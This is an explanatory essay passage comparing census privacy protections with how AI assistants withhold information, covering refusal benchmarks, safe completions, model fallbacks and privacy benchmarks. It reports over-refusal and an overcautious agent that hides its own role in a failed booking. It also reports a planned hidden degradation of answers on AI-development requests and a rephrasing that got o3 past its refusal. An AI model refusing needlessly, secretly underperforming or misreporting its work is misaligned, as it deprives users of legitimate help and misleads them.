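The 2010 tables are a sound basis for comparison because record swapping left the total population of every block unchanged. But the size of the population gap between districts matters as well as the number of maps that failed. For the districts Pennsylvania used, the gap was 0.04 percent by the 2010 tables and 0.32 percent by the test data. A voter in a district 0.3 percent too large has only slightly less influence than other voters, so the result is more a failure to meet a strict legal standard than a serious loss of representation. A mapmaker with only the noisy figures would also see districts that looked equal.

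The protection affected smaller districts more. A court had ordered the East Ramapo school district in New York to elect its board from separate wards, because district-wide elections often produced an all-white board. Kenny and colleagues predicted each voter's race from their name and census block, as an expert witness in the case had done, and had a computer draw 10,000 sets of wards. In the 2010 tables, 6,774 of these sets had two wards in which most registered voters were Black or Hispanic. In the protected test data, 56 percent of those 6,774 appeared to have only one. Someone using the protected data could have concluded that a second such ward could not be drawn, which is a loss of validity in Elliot and Purdam's sense.

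In Alabama's lawsuit over the method, the government's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Supplement Thomas Bryan's Supplemental Report* (2021) quotes Sam Wang and Ari Goldbloom-Helzner, who advised readers to treat the "dramatic claims" in an early version of the study with scepticism until it had passed peer review. A peer-reviewed journal published the study that October. By then the Bureau had decided to raise the privacy-loss budget and change later steps of the method, partly in response to this and other work by data users. The study's numbers therefore describe a version of the method that the Bureau never used for the 2020 census.

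### Comparing privacy noise with other errors

Census enumerators have always missed some people, counted others twice and put some homes in the wrong place. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2023) compares these errors with the effect of a later version of the 2020 method. The table gives the mean absolute error in a block's total population. The median inhabited block has 23 residents.

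| Source of error | Mean absolute error (people) |
|---|---|
| People missed or wrongly included | 5.5 |
| Other mistakes, such as misplaced homes | 1.5 |
| Swapping, the method used in 2010 | 0 |
| 2020 method, noise alone | 39.1 |
| 2020 method, after adjustment | 4.9 |

The adjustment in the last row turns the noisy figures into non-negative whole numbers that add up correctly across areas. It removes most of the noise because county and state figures are much more reliable than block figures, and the block figures have to agree with them.

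Both sides of the dispute can find support in this table. The privacy error is smaller than the error from missed and wrongly included people, but it adds to that error. If the errors are independent, their squares add, so Kenny and colleagues compare 1.5² + 5.5² ≈ 32.5 without the privacy error to 1.5² + 5.5² + 4.9² ≈ 56.5 with it. By this rough calculation, the new method increased the variance of block populations by about 75 percent.

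Swapping did less well on race, because it moved households of different races between blocks. The researchers found the two methods about equally accurate for counts of racial and ethnic groups. Few data users had complained about swapping, perhaps because they couldn't see what it did. As far as Kenny and colleagues know, the Bureau has never published a measure of the error swapping caused in the 1990, 2000 or 2010 census.

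Existing errors also matter when governments hand out money. The US Department of Education uses the Bureau's estimates of child poverty to divide funds between school districts. In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, Steed compared the money that districts lose through existing errors in those estimates with what they would lose if the Bureau adopted a differentially private method. The existing errors misdirected far more money, and they particularly harmed marginalised groups.

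Nobody knows the true number of poor children in each district, so the study had to simulate the error in the official figures. Steed, Acquisti and colleagues (2023) explain in *Response to comment on Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy* that they drew many alternative estimates at random from a bell curve around each official figure and calculated how the funding would change. They accepted an improvement to this step from four other statisticians.

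The study is a good reason to improve surveys and to design funding formulas that cope with uncertainty. It is a weaker defence of adding noise, because an agency chooses how much noise to add, whereas it cannot easily avoid missing some people. Added noise also does not help a district that has already lost money because of another error.

When a grant formula has a threshold, noise added to protect privacy could cost a district just above the threshold its whole grant, even if the average district is unaffected. Slides published by the National Academies show how using differentially private counts would change school districts' eligibility for two federal grants. For a grant that requires at least ten eligible children who make up more than 5 percent of all children, 99.6 percent of qualifying districts still qualified. About 0.4 percent of all districts wrongly lost eligibility, and about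 the same share wrongly gained it.

### Why small places and groups lose most

The 2020 method adds about the same amount of noise to a block whether 10 people live there or 1,000, so an error of three people that would be trivial in the larger block is serious in the smaller one. Other census errors grow with the population. Kenny and colleagues cite Bureau estimates that missed and wrongly included people cause an average error of 0.4 people in blocks with fewer than ten residents and 14.5 in blocks with more than 1,000. The privacy error is therefore small compared with other errors in big blocks, but it can be the largest error in tiny ones.

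Small groups have the same problem wherever they live. The typical error in a block's count for a racial group is about three people, which can be more than the number of group members living there. Counts of Hispanic residents were even less accurate, because the Bureau calculated them separately and gave that calculation a smaller share of the privacy-loss budget.

The adjustment step can also push errors in one direction. Because a count cannot fall below zero, the smallest blocks tend to gain people, and larger blocks have to lose them to keep the totals right. In the later test data, small blocks gained two or three people on average. In the April 2021 version, racially mixed voting precincts lost people to more uniform ones, partly because the Bureau had set the method to favour accuracy for the largest racial group in each area. Because these errors all point the same way, they don't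 cancel out as random errors would when someone adds up many precincts.

Health researchers divide deaths by population, so a population count that is too low makes the death rate too high. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* gives two examples. With the older method, the death rate for Black residents of McCulloch County, Texas, is 24 percent lower than with differential privacy, and the rate for Hispanic residents of Clarke County, Virginia, is 21 percent higher. The rates for white residents of these counties differ by 0.3 percent or less between the two methods. Anyone who compared the groups would have found a gap partly caused by the noise.

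Li, Coull and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping*, looked at whether such errors change the conclusions of a whole study. They counted deaths before age 65 in census tracts, areas of roughly 4,000 people, in Massachusetts and Georgia, and calculated death rates with the 2010 tables and with three sets of test data. After allowing for poverty, the rate for Black residents of Massachusetts was 16 percent higher than the rate for white residents with the 2010 tables, and 16 or 17 percent higher with the test data. In Georgia, all four sources gave 8 percent.

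The researchers also ran simulations in which they knew the right answer. In Massachusetts, where 6.6 percent of residents are Black and most live around Boston, estimates of the racial gap were too large by an average of 3.9 percent with the 2019 test data and 2.6 percent with the 2020 version. The 2022 version reduced this error to 0.2 percent. In Georgia, where 30.5 percent of residents are Black, even the early versions had little effect on the estimate's accuracy.

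The improvement came with a much weaker guarantee of privacy, because the 2022 version used an epsilon of 46.24, up from 6 in the first two versions. Li and colleagues tested only the two largest racial groups in two states, so their reassuring result may not hold for smaller groups such as Native Americans. They also treated the 2010 tables as correct, although swapping had already altered the counts by race.

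Coarsening lets an agency avoid publishing false numbers, but the harm to users is just as uneven. In *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, Johnson and Bowen consider how the 2026 ban on noise infusion would affect models that predict the effects of tax changes. They expect national estimates to remain feasible, but estimates for small groups and thinly populated areas to become less reliable.

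### The wrong ages in the Bureau's public files

Data users at least knew that the 2020 method would change their figures, but in an earlier case disclosure control damaged public files for years without anyone outside the Bureau noticing. *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files* (Alexander, Davern and Stevenson, 2010) reports errors in the samples of individual records the Bureau releases for research. The errors affected the 2000 census, the American Community Survey from 2003 to 2006 and the Current Population Survey, a source of official employment statistics, from 2004 to 2009.

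For people aged 65 and over, the number of men or women of a given age in these files differed by as much as 15 percent from the Bureau's own published tables. Alexander and colleagues report that the Bureau had misapplied a newer set of disclosure control procedures. The files showed too few people near retirement age working and too many of the very old, and their marriage rates were also wrong. A researcher using them to study when Americans retire would have got precise and plausible but false answers.

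Researchers found the error by comparing the files with tables that the Bureau had made from the same answers. They could not have found it from a single record, since a working woman of 78 is unusual but not impossible. Someone who has only one version of the data may therefore be unable to detect a loss of validity.

### How AI developers count needless refusals

The usual utility test for an AI assistant measures over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the assistant refuses. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). It also has 200 prompts that an assistant should refuse, so a model cannot get a perfect score by answering everything.

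OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024, is much larger. They used language models to write 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but are not, and picked out about 1,000 difficult ones. They found that models that refused more harmful prompts generally also refused more harmless ones. Both sets are now old and public, so a developer can train a model on them.

AI companies also report refusal rates in system cards, the documents that describe the testing of a new model. The rate on ordinary harmless requests can be well below 1 percent, as in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. These rates depend heavily on the prompts, which companies usually choose themselves, so they are better for comparing one company's models than for comparing companies.

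Small test sets also leave the refusal rate uncertain. If an assistant refuses none of 250 prompts, its true refusal rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A single rate for all harmless requests can hide high refusal rates for some users, just as a national average of census errors can hide large errors for some groups. Most people never ask about poisons or explosives, so the average may not reflect how often an assistant refuses a toxicologist who asks about poisons every day.

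### What refusal counts miss

A refusal is a loss of completeness, but the user knows that the assistant has not answered and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. An assistant can also leave out a fact without saying so, which is closer to the wrong ages in the Bureau's files. For example, a user might ask whether two medicines are safe together and get sound general advice that omits the dose at which the combination becomes dangerous. A test that counts refusals would record this question as answered.

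Vagueness is even harder to count. An assistant that replies "ask a professional" to a question about a lease has technically responded, and so has a company that passes a sensitive request to a weaker model, even if the answer is worse.

Agents can fail without refusing anything. In the clinic example, an overly cautious agent might withhold the user's insurance number from the booking desk, and the clinic would then reject the booking. If the agent reports only that no appointment was available, the user will not learn that its caution caused the failure.

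Some people stop asking after a refusal. If an assistant refuses two of a nurse's questions about overdoses, the nurse may never ask a third, and the refusal rate then falls because the assistant has lost a user. The UK survey had a similar gap, since it reached only researchers who had found the census file good enough to publish from. A company could learn more by interviewing people who have left, or by checking whether users come back after a refusal as often as after an ordinary answer.

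### Rerunning an assistant's tasks

A developer can borrow the method that Elliot and Purdam used on published research. It would give the same model each of a set of realistic tasks twice, once with its rules on withholding and once without them. Evaluators who didn't know which result was which would then judge whether the user would have ended up with the same booking, program repair or decision about a medicine. Because the version without rules may leak private facts, the test should use invented people and have no connection to outside systems.

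An evaluator who can compare an answer with a fuller one will find omissions more easily than the annotators recruited by Tamber and colleagues could. Alexander and colleagues were similarly able to see what was missing once they had the published tables.

The test also needs a control like Elliot and Purdam's unprotected copy. A language model often gives different answers to the same request, so some results will change by chance. Running the version without rules a second time shows how many.

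Suppose a developer tests 900 everyday tasks and 100 tasks from nurses who ask about dangerous doses. Between two runs without the rules, the outcome changes for 3 percent of tasks in each group. Between a run without the rules and a run with them, it changes for 3 percent of the everyday tasks and 23 percent of the nurses' tasks. Across all 1,000 tasks, the number of changed outcomes rises from 30 to 50, an increase of 2 percentage points that looks small even though the increase for the nurses is 20 points.

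A census table that differs from the true count is less accurate by definition, but an assistant should sometimes change an outcome by withholding information, for example by keeping a tenant's maximum rent from the landlord. People therefore have to decide which changes deprived the user of something they should have had. For hazardous knowledge, this may require experts, because a nurse and a poisoner could both use the same information about a drug's dose.

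The developer also has to choose the groups. Occupation, language, age and health are reasonable places to start, as are topics where harmless questions sound alarming. To sort real conversations this way, the developer would have to collect sensitive facts about the users it is trying to protect. It can avoid most of this by writing the groups into the test tasks, so that the same question comes once from a nurse, once from a worried parent and once from someone who gives no reason.

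## Choosing a form of withholding

An agency that finds a figure too revealing can leave it out, make it less specific, alter it, or show it only to people it has vetted. The US Census Bureau has used all four methods for business data, where the secret is usually how many people one firm employs or how much it pays them.

The Census Bureau's County Business Patterns series gives the number of establishments, their employees and their payroll for nearly 1,000 industries, down to the county level. According to the Bureau's *Differential Privacy Methodology for County Business Patterns Data* (2023), businesses use the series to judge markets and set sales quotas, and government agencies use it for planning. A former Bureau economist, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, uses breweries to show how these figures can expose a single business. If a county has one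 brewery, the county's total of brewery workers is that brewery's staff count. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own staff from the total to learn how many people the competitor employs.

The table below applies three methods to brewery workers in three imaginary counties.

| County | Breweries | True count | Suppression | Coarsening | Noise infusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 40 | withheld | 20–99 | 44 (high noise) |
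| Birch | 3 | 75 | withheld | 20–99 | 73 (moderate noise) |
| Cedar | 20 | 400 | 400 | 250–499 | 406 (low noise) |
| All three | 24 | 515 | 515 | 500–999 | 523 (low noise) |

### Leaving a figure out

Under suppression, the Bureau withholds Ash's figure because it describes a single business. It also has to withhold Birch's figure, which is safe on its own, because anyone could otherwise subtract Birch's and Cedar's figures from the total to get Ash's. Statisticians call Birch's missing figure a complementary suppression.

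A published total can reveal a business's value if that business dominates the total, even when many others contribute. *Using Noise for Disclosure Limitation of Establishment Tabular Data* (Evans, Zayatz and Slanta, 1998) gives the example of three establishments with values of 10,000, 300 and 200. The owner of the second can subtract 300 from the total of 10,500 and estimate the largest at 10,200, which is 2 percent too high. Under the "p-percent rule", an agency withholds a total if one contributor could estimate another's value to within a set percentage.

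County Business Patterns relied on suppression until 2007. The method leaves the remaining figures exact, and readers can see what is missing. But complementary suppressions remove a lot of harmless information. For a related set of state employment records, the Census Bureau's *Disclosure Proofing* (2003) put the loss from traditional methods at up to 60 percent of county or industry figures. Staff also have to track every special table they produce for a customer, which Evans and colleagues called "a programming nightmare", because one table could reveal a figure suppressed in another.

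A refusal is as visible as a gap in a table. But while the Bureau's rule depends only on the figures, an assistant trained to refuse usually judges what the user seems to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how easily that judgement can fail. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the electrical details needed to ignite a fireworks material from a distance. It gave full specifications when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when they asked for the same details more bluntly.

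### Giving a less specific answer

Mather notes that agencies have long coarsened data, but usually along with other methods. For many years, County Business Patterns gave a range for employment where the Bureau had withheld the exact number. Under the 2026 ban on noise infusion, coarsening has to provide most of the protection.

A coarse figure is true, but it may not answer the question. The EIG article warns that the Bureau might publish brewery employment only for whole states, which would be of little use to someone deciding whether to open a brewery in a particular county. One reader replied that this person could work out a typical brewery's staff from the thousands of other counties. That would help them plan the size of their brewery, but it would not show how many people local competitors employ.

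For personal facts, coarsening is often the best choice. If an agent tells a manager only that an employee will be away on Tuesday morning, the manager can arrange cover without learning about the clinic or the illness. Hazardous knowledge is harder to handle this way, because a general explanation may be too vague to help an honest user or still detailed enough to help a dangerous one.

OpenAI developed a training method called "safe completions" for such cases and used it for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response. It answers harmless questions in full, gives only general guidance where details would be dangerous, and refuses when even a partial answer would be unsafe, suggesting an alternative if it can. It then practises on many requests, and training reinforces the responses that earn a high reward:

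r = h × s

Here h is how helpful the response is and s is how well it complies with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a full set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation. A response can score well for helpfulness without doing what the user asked, for example by explaining a refusal clearly and offering a safer way to reach the same goal.

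OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. The old policy ruled out almost anything that resembled a request for advice on committing a crime. The test is now whether the response would make a crime materially easier. For example, the model may describe car thieves' methods in broad terms but may not give instructions.

To test the training method, Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts on sensitive topics from ChatGPT conversations, the safe-completion version was safer than the refusal-trained version when requests were ambiguous, and about as safe when they were clearly harmless or malicious. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about crime. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers rated 90 percent of its responses safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusal-trained version.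 They found its response more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent.

Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest score on this scale, and concrete, appropriate alternatives earn three points, so much of this gain may come from better refusals. Yuan and colleagues describe the gains on harmless and ambiguous requests, which matter more to honest users, as small but significant.

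The released models differed more. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. But GPT-5 was newer and more capable, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of safe completions.

A range such as 20–99 shows the reader how much detail is missing, but a general answer in fluent prose can look complete. GPT-5 avoided this problem in its response to the fireworks question. It named the specifications it would not give, referred the user to the manufacturer's data and offered a circuit formula without numbers. An assistant that coarsens an answer should also name the missing detail wherever doing so is safe.

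Later researchers have tried to get similar results without retraining the model. SafeSteer (2025) adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, pushing it towards safe content on the topic. ALTSTEER (2026) keeps the refusal but steers the model to explain it and suggest constructive alternatives.

### Passing the request to a weaker model

In June 2026 Anthropic introduced another way to give a less capable answer when it released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic reported that this "fallback" happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and promised to tell users each time.

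According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users see a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn the fallback off, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation. The classifiers also check files, web results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Developers who connect their own software to Fable must set up the fallback themselves. Otherwise, the software receives only a notice that the model has stopped.

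The rate for biologists was much higher than the 5 percent average. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions at launch so that it could release the model for other work sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the classifier's wide "safety margin" covered requests that were very likely harmless. The people who made those requests got worse answers for the sake of safety elsewhere, much as Birch lost its figure to protect Ash. But the Bureau can calculate which extra figures it must hide, whereas Anthropic needs a margin because its classifiers make mistakes.

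Anthropic can therefore narrow the margin by improving the classifiers. In August 2026 it retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. Fable could then answer everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic reported in its documentation that the next version, Fable 5.1, had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than its Opus 5 model.

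*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives some idea of how much a fallback reduces performance. On the Agents' Last Exam test, the system completed 22.8 percent of the tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6 percent of those passed to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty. Giving both models the same flagged tasks would be a fairer comparison.

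### Altering the answer

In 2007 the Census Bureau switched County Business Patterns from suppression to multiplicative noise, which changes each establishment's figures before the Bureau adds them up. Evans and colleagues had described the method nine years earlier. The Bureau first chooses at random whether to raise or lower a company's figures, then draws a multiplier for each of the company's establishments. For changes of about 10 percent, the multipliers would be close to 1.1 or 0.9. The Bureau keeps the percentage it actually uses secret.

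The method changes the values for all of a company's establishments in the same direction, since opposite changes could cancel out and reveal the company's true total. It also applies the same multiplier to an establishment in every table, so the tables agree with each other. Because increases and decreases are equally likely, the method does not raise or lower totals on average.

The noise is greatest where one business dominates. In the example with values of 10,000, 300 and 200, Evans and colleagues use multipliers of 1.11, 0.89 and 1.12:

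10,000 × 1.11 + 300 × 0.89 + 200 × 1.12 = 11,591

The total rises by 10.4 percent. If the second owner now subtracts 300, the estimate for the largest establishment is 13 percent too high instead of 2 percent. With values of 10,000, 8,000 and 5,000, the same multipliers change the total by only 3.6 percent, because the changes partly cancel out. In the brewery table, noise can partly cancel out across Cedar's 20 breweries, but Ash has nothing to cancel its noise.

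The Bureau also tells readers roughly how much it has changed each figure. According to its *County Business Patterns Methodology*, a G marks a change of less than 2 percent, an H a change of at least 2 but less than 5 percent, and a J a change of 5 percent or more. Before 2015 the Bureau withheld figures with high noise. Since 2017 it has published a figure only if it covers at least three establishments, so it would have left Ash out. County Business Patterns therefore combined noise with suppression. The Bureau is now looking for a replacement that complies with the 2026 ban.

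Noise suits these tables because most readers want totals, in which many small errors cancel out. An assistant's user often wants a single fact, so nothing cancels the error. If a nurse asks for a drug's maximum dose and the assistant adds 10 percent, the nurse gets a wrong dose and, without a warning, has no reason to check it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules that treat misleading answers differently from refusals. Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows it to decline without giving a reason, but considers it dishonest to present a deliberately weakened result as full work. OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) says that, by default, the assistant should not mislead users by making false statements or by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The assistant may keep an operator's instructions confidential, but it should not lie to protect them.

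Anthropic came close to breaking its own principle when it launched Fable 5. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out a passage in the model's system card about requests for help developing advanced language models. Anthropic planned to make Claude less effective on these requests without switching models, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to WinBuzzer (2026). Critics objected that users could mistake a deliberately worse answer for an ordinary error. Someone building a training system might then base technical decisions on that answer.

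Within days, Anthropic admitted that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should stop restricting these requests altogether. His objection to the restriction is separate from the objection to hiding it, because a restriction can be honestly announced and still be unnecessary.

Approximating data is consistent with both companies' rules if the assistant says openly that it has done so. If a charity asks an assistant to summarise its clients' health records for a public report, the assistant could add noise to the counts and state how large the changes might be. This is close to what the Bureau did, and it serves a reader who wants totals. An assistant could also replace real customers with invented ones in a file for testing software, if it labels them as invented.

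The warning has to reach whoever relies on the answer. If an agent tells its user that it has altered a date but sends the altered date to a manager without comment, it has still deceived the manager. Some facts are useless when approximate, even if the assistant clearly labels them as approximate. For the maximum dose of a drug, the assistant should give the exact figure or decline to answer.

### Restricting who gets the full answer

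The Census Bureau also lets some outside researchers use confidential data in secure research data centres, many of them at universities. The researchers must have an approved project, pass a background check and swear an oath of confidentiality. If they break the oath, they face the same criminal penalties as employees. In the brewery example, an approved researcher could see that Ash has 40 brewery workers but could not publish that number, because Bureau staff check all results before they leave the centre.

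This arrangement preserves nearly all of the data's usefulness for the few people who qualify. Everyone else still needs a public version, and even approved researchers have to wait for clearance and work under supervision.

AI companies have similar programmes for people who need help with sensitive cybersecurity or biology work. The table shows their main terms as of late 2026, from OpenAI's guide to its Daybreak programme, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

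| Programme | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, organisations and governments | Identity or organisation checks; defensive security work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | Approval for advanced, authorised security testing |
| OpenAI biology access | Organisations | Research that fits the institution's mission; report misuse within 24 hours |
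| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business checks; organisations must meet security requirements |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence of professional security testing; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations testing critical systems | Review with the US government; up to 25 users |

Approval reduces refusals without removing every safeguard. Daybreak is off by default, so users have to turn it on for their requests. Blue covers some models, but GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red. The system may still refuse an approved user's request or send it to a fallback model. Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide.

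Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has delayed Red Team decisions. It bans some activities at every access level, including extortion and attacks that make a service unavailable. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to serve clients.

Both companies also reserve some models for approved customers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 as the same model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, but available only to vetted organisations. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3 percent and Fable 74.6 percent, a difference that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. The gap could be much larger for someone who works mainly on tasks the safeguards block. OpenAI's counterpart for biology is GPT-Rosalind. An update to OpenAI's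 *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced that eligible organisations worldwide could use it from September 2026.

These programmes have less control over what happens to an answer than a research data centre does. Bureau staff can stop a revealing table from leaving the building, but a verified user receives the assistant's answer immediately. The companies rely more on monitoring and the threat of ending access. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it store their data so it can look for misuse. Users may have to give up some of their own privacy to get a fuller answer, for example by submitting a copy of their passport.

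Verification also gives the companies power over who can do certain kinds of work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that they now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. Independent testers cannot apply for Red or Red Team Access, however skilled they are. Mistakes in the process can also shut out people who had qualified. OpenAI removed some people's access to Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification, then apologised and asked them to apply again.

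The user can decide who gets access to personal facts, for example by approving in advance what the agent sends to the clinic and to the manager. The agent would then need to check that it has the clinic's real address, but neither recipient would need to join a programme.

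## Comparing options on a chart of risk against usefulness

Every form of withholding can be adjusted. An agency can add more or less noise, use wider or narrower ranges, and suppress more or fewer figures. Each setting gives a different mix of disclosure risk and utility, and a risk-utility map plots all the settings on one chart. *Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility* (Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes, 2001) works out the mathematics of the map for noise infusion. AI researchers now compare agents on similar charts.

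### How the map works

The horizontal axis shows utility and the vertical axis shows disclosure risk, so the bottom right is best. Each setting of a method is a point. As the agency adds noise, the point moves down and to the left, tracing a curve. The agency can draw a horizontal line at the highest risk it will tolerate and choose the most useful point on or below it.

To calculate the points, the agency needs a definition of each axis. Duncan and colleagues imagine an honest user who wants to know the average of a population and a snoop who wants one person's value. For each of them, they take the mean squared error of the estimate and divide 1 by it, so a smaller error gives a higher score:

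U = n / (σ² + λ²)

R = 1 / λ², if the snoop knows which record is the target's

R = n / ((n + 1)σ² + λ²), if the snoop does not know

Here n is the number of records, σ² is the variance of the original data and λ² is the variance of the noise. A snoop who cannot find the right record guesses the average, and the last formula assumes the target's value is a typical distance from that average.

Suppose a file holds 100 incomes in thousands of dollars, with a variance of 25, so a typical income is about $5,000 above or below the average. The table shows the results without noise and at three noise levels. The dollar figures are root mean square errors.

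| Noise variance | Utility | User's error in the average | Risk, record known | Snoop's error, record known | Risk, record unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | $500 | unlimited | $0 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 3.33 | $550 | 0.200 | $2,240 | 0.040 |
| 25 | 2.00 | $710 | 0.040 | $5,000 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.80 | $1,120 | 0.010 | $10,000 | 0.038 |

If the agency wants the snoop to be wrong by at least $5,000, the highest risk it can tolerate is 0.04. It needs a noise variance of 25, which halves the utility, if the snoop knows the record, but no noise if the snoop doesn't. Making records harder to link to people, such as by releasing only a sample, can therefore preserve a lot of utility.

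Raising the noise variance from 25 to 100 lowers the risk only from 0.040 to 0.038, but reduces utility by 60 percent. The risk falls so little because, at 100, a snoop who has found the right record would do better to ignore it and guess the average.

Duncan and colleagues found a similar flat stretch in real data. The data came from an experiment in which two other researchers added noise to 64,998 housing survey records, then tried to identify 771 unusual households. The share they identified fell only slightly even when the noise became very large. Duncan and colleagues concluded that there was little point in raising the noise variance above about a fifth of the data's own variance.

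### Ruling out the worse options

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. An agency can discard any dominated option without deciding how much privacy matters. The remaining options form the frontier.

The agency compares two methods by drawing a curve for each and checking which is more useful at the same risk. Duncan and colleagues did this with the household incomes of part-time private school teachers. One method added the same amount of noise to every income, and the other doubled the noise variance for incomes above $35,000. The second method kept the data more useful at the highest tolerable risk when the snoop knew that the target's income was higher than 99 percent of the others.

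The result could differ for another target. When Duncan and colleagues looked at the teacher with the lowest income, $2,000, no amount of equal noise brought the risk below the limit. The published figures could not be negative, so a snoop who guessed the smallest one would be at most $2,000 too low. An agency therefore needs a separate chart for each kind of snoop it is worried about.

Usefulness also needs to be measured separately for each important use of the data. *Database Security and Confidentiality* (Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes, 2004) examines noise that preserves the correlations between the variables it changes. If the noise has a fifth of the data's variance, the variance of an estimated average rises by 20 percent. An estimate of how one variable changes with another loses nothing if both variables are noisy, but it is on average a sixth too small if only the explanatory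 variable is.

Even with a perfect chart, someone still has to choose between the options. In the income example, a noise variance of 5 is more useful and riskier than one of 25, so neither dominates. The $5,000 limit decided between them, but it was a judgement about how much harm a more accurate guess would do, which the chart doesn't show. Cox, Karr and Kinney (2011), in *Risk-Utility Paradigms for Statistical Disclosure Limitation*, argue that risk-utility methods are powerful guides to thinking about the problem but not a sound basis for acting on it.

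### Agents with a written privacy policy

AI researchers usually plot privacy instead of risk, which moves the best corner to the top right. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, May 2026) placed 22 models on such a chart.

Each model acts for a user and receives a document, a task and a written privacy policy. It then talks to another AI model that asks for both the facts the task needs and the facts the policy protects. The test has 7,852 cases in ten fields, including medicine, recruitment and housing. A typical case has about four needed facts and six protected ones. The policy may list the protected facts, describe them as a category such as contact information, or allow only a vaguer version of them, such as a country but not a city. The other model may ask directly, pretend to be an auditor, or narrow down the answer with yes-or-no questions.

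Software then searches the conversation for each fact. The privacy score is the percentage of protected facts that the model kept hidden, and the utility score is the percentage of needed facts that it passed on. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Privacy | Utility | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 99.2 | 89.5 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9 | 84.8 | 92.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.6 | 82.8 | 91.2 |
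| GLM-4.7-Flash | 98.9 | 61.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 71.9 | 87.6 | 79.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 58.6 | 81.8 | 70.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 46.8 | 77.7 | 62.2 |

The strongest models withheld more than 99 percent of the protected facts and still passed on most of what the task needed. Several small models that anyone can download did far worse, and the weakest leaked more than half the protected facts.

GPT-5.4 dominates Gemma-4-31B, and GPT-5.4 or GLM-5.1 dominates each of the other models in the test. Neither GPT-5.4 nor GLM-5.1 dominates the other, because GLM-5.1 passed on more of the needed facts but leaked 0.77 percent of the protected ones, compared with 0.14 percent for GPT-5.4. The two look almost level on a privacy scale that runs to 100, although GLM-5.1 leaked more than five times as much. A company that valued a point of privacy at more than about seven points of utility would choose GPT-5.4.

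A dominated model can still be a sensible choice if the chart leaves out something that matters. SmolLM3-3B is small enough to run on a user's own device, so the user does not have to send private documents to an AI company. The chart does not show this advantage because the test measures only the model's answers to the questioner.

Zheng and colleagues also tested three of the weaker models with PrivacyChecker, a program that makes a model check its information flows. Ministral-3-3B's privacy score rose from 48 to 76, and its utility fell from 82 to 80. Apertus-70B improved on both measures, so the version with the checker dominates the one without it. A model that starts below the frontier can gain privacy without losing utility.

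### Agents that have to work out the rules

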